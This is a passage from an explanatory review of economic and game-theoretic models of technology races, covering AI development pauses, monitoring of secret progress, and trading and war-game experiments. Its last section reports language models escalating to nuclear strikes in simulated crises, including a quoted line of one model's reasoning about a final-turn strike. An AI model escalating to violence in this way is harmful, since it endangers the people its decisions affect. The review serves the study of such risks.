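A follower that cannot win by ordinary means may try something riskier. Cabral and Anderson showed in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the follower can also quit, and does so once the leader is far enough ahead. Until then it gambles, even if gambling yields slower progress on average than steady work. If it can no longer gamble, it quits at the slightest disadvantage, as in the 1983 model.

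The leader may also gamble when the follower is close to quitting, because one lucky advance would then drive the follower out. Liu found that the leader does this if the risky method is somewhat better than the safe one on average, but not by enough to justify the risk otherwise.

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) explains the gamble by the cost of catching up. The standard method becomes more expensive the further behind a firm is, because the firm has to acquire more of the leader's knowledge. A "crazy" method is less likely to work, but its cost does not depend on the gap, and one success puts the follower in front. The follower switches to the crazy method once the gap is large enough. After that, it makes the same effort however far behind it falls, so the leader cannot discourage it by pulling further away.

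Andrews's example is the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In the 1980s most researchers expected to find them among organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller, two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in those compounds and instead tried perovskites, a class of oxides. Their material worked at a temperature far above the previous record.

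For a military that is behind in speed, the crazy method might be to remove human approval or to use software that it has barely tested. Changing settings takes minutes, whereas better sensors and networks take years to build. In the delegation game, the follower accepts a higher expected cost of machine error, c, for a chance to catch up. A large lead could therefore push the rival to delegate more dangerously before the rival gives up the race.

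Breakthroughs change who is ahead, but a follower can't count on one arriving in time. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including AI and Formula 1 racing. New records came in bursts separated by long plateaus, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. In the paper's model, most records come from refining the best existing solution and a few from starting afresh. A follower without access to the best solution has to rely on the rare fresh starts.

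### From patents to decision speed

Epsilon-preemption depends on experience that compounds, so that the leader's chances always exceed the follower's. A speed advantage can compound if faster decisions produce better data or help to build the next system. But an advantage in reaction time alone is limited, because reaction time cannot fall below zero. A side that responds in a tenth of a second can save at most that tenth, while a rival that takes a full second can save up to a second. The gap therefore tends to shrink, although even a tiny gap may matter where the first to act takes everything.

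A lead also doesn't discourage a follower who can copy the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an AI race with a follower six months behind, distinguishes two measures of a lead. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop before losing the lead. If the follower repeats the leader's progress twice as fast as the leader first made it, a six-month lag lets the leader pause for only three months.

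According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the best American AI model's test-score lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Those scores do not measure how quickly either country's armed forces could put the models to use.

The models also assume that losing does the follower no further harm. A firm that leaves a patent race stops paying and keeps its other business. Suppose instead that in the two-stage example the loser suffers damage D when its rival succeeds. A follower that quits then has a position worth −0.67D, because its rival will eventually succeed. Reaching the second stage would give it a position worth 16 − 0.4D. The improvement is 16 + 0.27D, and a yearly chance of 0.2 of achieving it is worth 3.2 + 0.053D.

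With a running cost of 4, the follower therefore stays if D is greater than 15, which is 15 percent of the prize's value. If the harm from losing equals the value of the prize, the follower will pay up to 8.5 a year to stay, compared with 3.2 in the patent race. A larger lead may not make such a follower quit.

States often see security contests this way. They can stop racing to build a particular machine, but they still face the danger that a rival will use it against them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought lagging behind a rival was unacceptable. Protection that makes defeat less harmful, such as the sea around Britain in Jervis's example, lowers D and makes it easier to stop trying to catch up.

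If the follower quits in the 1983 model with steps, the leader slows to the cheapest pace and continues until it wins the prize. The leading side in a military race would, in the same position, have less reason to cut its reaction time further, but also little reason to hand decisions back to people while its machines still gave it the advantage.

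## Models in which racing endangers both sides

In the patent models, winning poses no danger to the winner. If going too fast can cause a disaster that harms both sides, the leader has a reason to slow down that those models leave out. Whether it does slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do next.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's choice sets the chance of disaster for everyone. Suppose there are two teams, each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and skill and risk-taking matter about equally to winning. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. It rises to 67 percent if both teams know both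 capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams in this model cannot slow down to see whether the others follow, but later models added that possibility.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 patent-race model. The new paper appeared shortly after several heads of AI laboratories called for slower development.

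At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) can grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A firm above the threshold remains in danger even if it pauses, until the threshold catches up.

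A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is how strongly the firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Racing means always moving at speed 1. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety measures allow, while keeping the ability to speed up again. If two firms are level and both pace, they move along the threshold together at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

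Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing hazard. Two cutoffs then divide the possible outcomes:

- **(1 − g)(α − β)** is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this, both firms earn more by racing, and pacing cannot last.
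- **(1 − g)α** is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing to speed g while its rival races on. If the effective hazard is above this, the leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows, so constant racing is not an equilibrium.

Racing and pacing are both equilibria when the effective hazard is between the cutoffs. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both are equilibria at an effective hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. The payoffs below are multiples of the leader's current rate of profit, and the last one follows from the same formulas.

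| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.3448 |
| Paces until level, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.370 |

By slowing down, the leader loses about 1.5 percent if the follower keeps racing after drawing level, and gains about 7 percent if the follower then paces. This is an assurance game, in which the leader would like to slow down but can't get the better result unless the follower paces too.

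### When a leader waits

A follower in the 1983 patent race gives up at the smallest disadvantage. In this model, a leader with a small lead may let the follower catch up so that the two can pace together afterwards. The leader must hold back longer before that benefit begins if the lead is larger. In the example, waiting is better than racing forever if the lead is less than about 0.29, roughly three times the lead in the table.

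The leader also must not be too far above the threshold. Two equally advanced firms that are slightly above it do best to pause until safety research catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because a pause would mean a long period of danger without growth. In the example, where the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, firms switch from pausing to racing at about 0.65 above it. An agreement to pace may therefore fail if it comes too late, even though the danger is greater by then.

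Pacing becomes easier to sustain if the hazard is higher, if firms care more about the future or if safety research is faster. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard instead grows with the overshoot, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

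Firms in this model consider only their own lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Because they don't, a hazard low enough for both firms to prefer racing could still be far too high for the public.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

So far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But AI laboratories often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the capability starts to earn profits and create danger.

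A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead once the rival races too. With a flat hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the firm gains by cheating if the lag is longer than about 0.61 units of time, which corresponds to a secret lead of about 0.30. If the lag is shorter, the prospect of starting a race deters the firm from cheating. Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff.

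Armstrong and colleagues found that more information increases the danger, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that can respond to each other can also use information to catch cheating, and the risk of being caught discourages it. Firms may therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator watch their internal research.

### Stopping for good

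In an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. Danger comes only from advancing, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm then keeps the profits from what it has already built.

Suppose profits follow the same formula and the hazard rises as the technology advances. A firm whose rival has stopped gains profit growth of α by continuing but risks losing everything, so it stops when the hazard reaches α. If both firms are still advancing at that point, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and have the same reason to stop. Stopping therefore makes both firms safe, while continuing increases the danger and leaves each facing a stronger rival. In every equilibrium, both firms have stopped by the time the hazard reaches α.

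The two firms would do better jointly if they stopped before this bound, but each ignores the harm its progress does to the other's profits. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, their best joint outcome is to stop at a hazard of 0.25, but competition leads them to continue to 0.5.

The bound also requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. In the paper's numerical example, the hazard is 1 a year, the interest rate is 10 percent, and α and β are again 0.5 and 0.25. A safe stop by both firms is worth ten years of current profit, while racing forever is worth less than 1.2 years. Because this gap is so large, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that the other has stopped.

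### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

That tolerance for slow news disappears if each firm suspects that the other would never stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and measure trust by the odds that the rival is not. They find three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, two firms that are willing to stop may both stop at once, or may both race forever.
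- With high trust, it pays to stop first if the rival would otherwise probably hold out. The chance that two willing firms race forever is then limited, and the limit falls with the square of the odds.

When news takes 3.3 years on average, the boundaries are about a 7 percent and a 26 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop. Both are low because racing is so dangerous in the example.

With the chance fixed at 8.3 percent and news arriving faster, the table gives the value of four plans in years of current profit. The "stopping together" plan assumes that a willing rival stops on the same date. Under "waiting for proof", a side races past that date and stops only after learning that the rival has stopped.

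| Average delay of news | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes 3.3 years to arrive, a firm that expects a willing rival to stop on the agreed date does best to stop then too. If proof takes a year, the firm does better to wait for it, because the shorter wait adds less danger. But if both firms wait, neither stops, and since stopping first is still worse than racing, both race to disaster. If proof takes six months, stopping first is slightly better than racing, because a willing rival would follow soon enough.

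Even then, the upper limit on the chance that two willing firms never stop is 90 percent, which is a weak guarantee. Instant news would lower the limit to 30 percent, and only more trust could lower it further. A modest improvement in monitoring could thus break an agreement between rivals to stop on a common date, unless one of them is prepared to stop first.

These results also depend on firms being unable to resume once they stop. If a firm can resume, its rival's threat to do the same can sustain either a stop before the bound or a race beyond it.

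### How a pause uses up its own warning time

Governments that agree to pause expect to be able to resume. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how long two countries could keep up a verified pause in AI development. In the paper's model, the leader is six months ahead, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted.

This is because the follower gets most of its progress, 81 percent at the start, from diffusion, which means learning what the leader has already discovered. Each month, diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of whatever gap remains. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own slower research. If that research runs at a constant speed, and diffusion initially contributes u times as much as it does, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is

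(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 1 when there is no diffusion, about 2 when u is 3.9 and about 3 when u is 15.8. Gan took the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than from data. Gan then worked backwards to find how much diffusion that figure implied.

During the pause, both countries stop capability research but continue to add computing power. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed. This shortens the response window, the time a side has to respond to a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive.

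Gan combines the shrinking window with a game. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly breaks out and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch it within the window, the other country restarts and both get 1. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even when an attempt would have a 68 percent chance of success.

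A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption of this base case.

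| Assumption | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Base case: computing power doubles every six months, and a country can restart at once | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research, which cuts the risk of disaster during the pause from 10 to 6.8 percent | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
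| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Safety research extends the agreement by making cooperation more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The date of 31.8 months depends partly on the pause's planned length of 36 months, because after 31.8 months the pause would end before a side that cheated could catch up.

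The last row shows why near-equals find a pause harder. The follower is still six months behind, but it catches up in 4.4 months. If monitoring cost half as much, even these two countries could begin an agreement, because they would need a window of less than 3.5 months.

Two of Gan's assumptions are open to doubt. One is that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a leader that has halted. Gan's simulation suggests otherwise if only the finish matters. A follower that cheats from the start does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

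The other assumption is that a race is only moderately dangerous. The game puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent, whereas Gan's simulation puts it at 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable again after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

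### Moratoria out of self-interest

In Gan's model, countries always do better by advancing unless someone is watching them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states might choose a moratorium on superintelligence without being watched. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for such a ban in 2025.

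In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of being first, but if a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. Technological uncertainty is measured by σ, and when σ is high, a lead or a sprint has less effect on who wins.

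For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| W | σ | A state pauses if its rival does, when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner make pausing easier.

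When one state is ahead, it can choose to pause while the other still races. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy. For any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses and the follower races, regardless of what the other does. Racing against a paused front-runner raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent.

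The model understates what a state would give up in a real moratorium. In the model, a state that "pauses" can still reach superintelligence, more slowly but without risk, so it gives up only some of its chance of being first. Under a ban with no end date, it would also give up superintelligence itself.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are assigning C a higher value, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is what C measures.

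### When more danger brings less restraint

In the pacing and moratorium models, a greater danger makes rivals more willing to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a larger possible catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, because nations prefer a slim chance of survival by moving first to no chance by following.

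The models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether holding back makes a side safer. If the rival will go ahead regardless and its disaster would strike everyone, a side that stays out is still exposed to the disaster and has no chance of the prize. A worse potential disaster gives a side more reason to hold back if doing so lowers the danger or leads the rival to hold back too.

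Danger that persists after both firms stop advancing can have a similar effect. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin* that includes such danger, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race, because firms that already live with a severe risk have less of a future to protect. They are restrained by how quickly the danger grows as they advance.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore consider mergers and limits on resources as remedies, along with ways for firms to commit themselves.

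Some of these results are more general than others. The stopping bound in *Racing to Ruin* holds for a wide class of profit formulas. The two cutoffs for pacing hold for many shapes of hazard but assume one particular profit formula. Gan's proof that a pause uses up its response window assumes only that the follower's research capacity keeps growing. By the same logic, a pause that also froze both sides' computing power would not use up the window.

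Gan's dates and Roussel's thresholds come from payoffs that the modellers chose. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control in the game. Gan's model therefore cannot establish whether a real pause could last 19 months or 19 weeks.

### Speed of development and speed of reaction

All of these models describe how fast rivals develop a technology, which takes months or years. In combat, what matters is how fast a deployed machine reacts. Slowing research does not make deployed weapons react more slowly, and two forces that have stopped all research can still let their machines fire without human approval.

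Two conditions that support restraint in the models are also harder to meet in a race for reaction speed. The first is that a side can notice cheating before it becomes decisive, which both pacing and pausing require. A laboratory needs months to build a secret lead, but a hidden change to a weapon's settings could leave the rival almost no time to respond. The second is that the danger is fairly constant. In the AI models it grows as the technology advances, but two automated forces may be harmless to each other for years and become dangerous within minutes of a crisis.

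The two kinds of race can still speed each other up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race to develop AGI would also speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Slower AGI development could delay these effects, even if it did nothing about automated weapons already in service.

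## Experiments with traders, bidders, war-gamers and language models

Formal models predict what rivals will do if they weigh their options correctly. Experimenters can check whether people behave that way, and can change one rule of a race while keeping the rest the same. Economists have done this in small laboratory markets, where students earn money by reaching an exchange before one another. Researchers who study war use surveys and simulated crises, played by people or, more recently, language models.

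### Batch auctions against continuous trading

Most stock exchanges trade continuously, handling each order as it arrives. A batch auction collects the orders that arrive over a short interval and executes them together at one price. *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) compared the two rules with 144 participants in 24 markets of six traders each.

A trader could be a market maker or a sniper. A market maker posts one price to buy at and a higher one to sell at. A sniper waits for news to make those prices out of date, then trades on them before the maker can change them. Traders in either role could rent a faster connection, which cut the delay in reaching the exchange from half a second to a tenth of a second. Software carried out the trades, so the participants' reflexes made no difference.

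Traders in the continuous market face a prisoner's dilemma. They all see the same news, so a faster connection gives nobody more information, and all six would earn more if nobody paid for one. But a slow sniper loses to a fast one, and snipers exploit a slow maker more often than a fast one. In the batch market, the exchange executed orders every three seconds. A fast sniper could exploit a slow maker only if news arrived during a particular 0.4 seconds of each interval, or 13 percent of the time.

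The table gives averages for the continuous market first and the batch market second. The price gap is the smallest difference between a maker's buying and selling prices, in experimental currency.

| Market conditions | Rented speed | Acted as snipers | Price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News every 4 seconds on average | 56.1% and 19.7% | 31.0% and 20.8% | 0.23 and 0.10 |
| News every second, few outside investors | 69.0% and 31.7% | 58.1% and 14.5% | 0.68 and 0.18 |
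| News every second, more investors, dearer speed | 69.2% and 20.7% | 49.5% and 14.0% | 0.71 and 0.15 |

The theory behind the experiment predicts that everyone rents speed in a continuous market and nobody does in a batch market. Participants rented less speed than predicted in the continuous market and more than predicted in the batch market, but the batch rule still cut demand for speed by more than half under all three conditions.

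Competition continued, but it shifted from speed to price. More traders became market makers, and they undercut each other until the price gap was close to 0.1, the smallest the software allowed.

A flaw in the software also left a small reward for speed in the batch market. If two orders in the same batch had the same price, the earlier one still went first. Aldrich and López Vargas think this hardly affected the results. Any effect would have made speed more attractive, so a correct version might have reduced demand for it further.

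Traders could stop paying for the fast connection at any moment, but most of those in continuous markets kept it. A race can therefore persist even when nobody has sunk money into it and anyone can leave. The participants could not talk to each other, so the experiment can't show whether they could have agreed to stop. Aldrich and López Vargas add that people rarely cooperate in games with three or more players. Two states might therefore find it easier to cooperate than six traders did.

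### Delaying everyone and delaying only the attackers

A speed bump, a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to orders, is a smaller change than a batch auction. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested several designs in a pilot experiment with 56 students at the University of Toronto.

The students played 28 scored rounds, most of them in groups of three. In each round, they raced to trade on one out-of-date price, and the student whose order arrived first won 100 experimental coins. If the computer that had posted the price cancelled it first, nobody won anything. Each student began the round with 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. Spending them all cut the student's average delay from 5 seconds to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the group.

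| Speed bump | Average share of the budget spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Same fixed delay for students and computer | 75.1% |
| Random delay for students and computer | 71.1% |
| Fixed delay for students only | 60.3% |
| Random delay for students only | 58.7% |

Delaying everyone by the same amount had no effect, because the order that would have arrived first without the delay still arrived first. Khapko and Zoican's model predicts that a random delay for everyone increases spending, but the table shows a small fall that is not statistically significant.

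Delaying only the students gave the computer time to cancel. The computer took a random time to do so, averaging five seconds, so a fixed five-second delay gave it a 63 percent chance of cancelling before any student's order could arrive. That cut the expected prize from 100 coins to 37, while a one-second delay cut it only to 82. Yet lengthening the delay from one second to five reduced spending on speed by just a sixth. The students were still racing each other for what was left, and even 37 coins was more than the whole budget for speed.

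These results bear on the idea of a speed limit for automated weapons. Suppose one side's machines respond in two seconds and the other's in six. If a treaty made both sides add ten seconds to every response, the faster side would still be four seconds ahead and would have as much reason as before to keep its lead. If the treaty instead banned any response in less than ten seconds, both would respond at ten, and neither would gain by getting faster. A batch auction resembles the second treaty, since every order that arrives before the close counts equally. The delay imposed only on students resembles a third arrangement, in which a potential victim gets time to move out of danger.

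### Acting too early and acting at the last moment

Speed can also mean acting too early. In Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), *Preemption Games*, 72 students watched the value of an investment fluctuate on a screen, with an upward trend. Each had a private cost between 50 and 80 points. A student who pressed the space bar received the current value minus that cost, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. In some periods each student had their own opportunity, while in others three students shared one and only the first to press received the payoff.

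Anderson and colleagues ran two versions, the second of which made waiting more worthwhile. Students with no rivals invested at a median value of about 80 in the first version and 87 in the second. With two rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both. Competition made students invest earlier and removed the effect of the stronger reason to wait. A military facing rivals might likewise field an automated system just as early whether another year of testing would teach it a lot or a little.

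The students hurried more with practice. In periods when the value rose high enough for almost everyone to invest, Anderson and colleagues found that students with rivals at first held out for a profit of about 7 or 8 points. Over 25 periods, this fell by roughly 3 points in one version of the experiment and 5 in the other.

Of the three students, the one with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest won less than 5 percent. When the student with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5 points. A small disadvantage did not settle the race, unlike in the 1983 patent-race model, where the follower gives up because it can see that it is behind. These students did not know each other's costs, and they learned only after the period ended whether a rival had already invested.

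Auctions with a fixed closing time tempt bidders to do the opposite and wait until the last moment, because a bid in the final seconds leaves rivals no time to respond. If each late bid extends the auction, rivals always have time to respond, and a bidder gains much less by waiting. Late bidding was far more common on eBay, which used a fixed close, than in Amazon's auctions, which used extensions, but the two sites also differed in other ways. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), whom Aldrich and López Vargas cite among the forerunners of their own work, ran both rules in a laboratory and found that the closing rule alone was enough to produce the difference.

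Students in the investment game rushed because a rival could act at any time, while bidders in auctions with a fixed closing time waited because nobody could bid after it. Extending the auction after a late bid removes the reason to wait without making anyone slower. A similar rule in a crisis would guarantee each side time to respond after the other's latest move.

### Delegation as a threat

RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game with human players for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and chose how much freedom to give those systems. Some used that choice to signal resolve to the other side. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND called the work exploratory. A game of this kind can show that machines might escalate a crisis further than people want,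 but not how likely this is.

The players' use of autonomy as a signal suggests a reason to delegate decisions other than speed. A government that hands a decision to a machine may convince its rival that it can no longer back down, just as a driver in the game of chicken forces the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Each respondent saw a randomly assigned warning that was either vague or explicitly threatened nuclear use, by ordinary means or through a system that would launch automatically.

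Respondents found explicit threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three surveys also produced some evidence that automating a threat makes it more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent", so the case for automating a threat is weaker than the case for making it explicit.

An automated threat can also speed up a race. Members of the public who read one saw Russia as more dangerous, wanted more military spending and were less supportive of nuclear disarmament than those who read a vague threat. Compared with those who read an explicit threat without automation, they also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely. The Members of Parliament did not share this worry about accidental use, although they are closer to such decisions.

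The surveys measured how people react to a rival's automation, not whether they would automate their own weapons. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers. Someone who would give in on a questionnaire might not do so as a minister accountable to allies and voters.

### Language models with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash made the decisions as the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Payne built on a study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts.

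Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game at once. Nine games had no deadline in the story, though they ended after 40 turns. Twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win.

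The wins below don't include games that a model played against itself. Payne scored actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He gave the models only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without and with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 and 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 and 198 |
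| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 and 180 |

Almost all the extra escalation came from GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The other two models were about as aggressive with a deadline as without one. Claude lost more often with a deadline, partly because GPT-5.2 escalated more.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning in one game gives a motive for escalating on the last turn. It was behind in a contest for mining rights, noted that "there is no future turn to recover", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. A last turn also removes the fear of later retaliation. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline.

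The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the stories differed too. Games without a deadline concerned alliances or a rising power. In some games with a deadline, the model's government faced destruction, or whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, but thinks the deadline matters more because each model behaved consistently across stories. Payne also mentions that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that its survival depended on striking first. A stronger test would repeat the same story many times, with a deadline in half of the games.

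### Going first, falling behind and backing down

Payne reports a "modest" first-mover advantage of 56 percent, meaning that the side the instructions called the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither moved first in the ordinary sense. The result is also weak evidence of an advantage, because a fair coin tossed 18 times comes up heads at least 10 times in about 41 percent of trials.

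The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and 8 ended in a comeback victory. A side that was behind could recover by suddenly becoming more violent, because violence gained territory. This resembles the race models in which a follower gambles once ordinary effort can no longer win. In one game, Claude was about a point short of outright victory one turn before the deadline. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

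Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in the 21 games. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, made up 6.9 percent of choices. The scoring partly explains this, since a side that eased off while its rival pressed on would lose territory, but it does not explain why a model that was certain to lose never tried to settle.

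Accidents made some outcomes worse than either side had chosen. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with something more extreme, and only that side would know it was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of smaller nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

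Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in such games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), which Payne cites, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne's results are therefore better evidence about what might happen if governments let such models decide than about what human leaders would do.

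### Small stakes and few games

The laboratory markets give the clearest evidence about the effect of rules. Aldrich and López Vargas changed how the exchange handled orders but kept the traders' incentives otherwise the same, so the rule almost certainly caused the fall in demand for speed. But the stakes were small. A participant who broke even took home about $17, and students in the investment game earned $19.56 on average. A state that fears defeat would probably keep spending on speed long after a student would have stopped.

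The markets also left out a reason for restraint, since speed cost traders only money and could not start a war by mistake. The results therefore show that people will buy speed when it is profitable, but not how much danger they would accept to get it.

The simulated crises include such dangers, but nobody suffers the consequences. The simulations also change many things at once. With 21 games spread over seven stories and three models, one unusual game can noticeably change a percentage. For example, GPT-5.2's record without a deadline is based on four games against other models.

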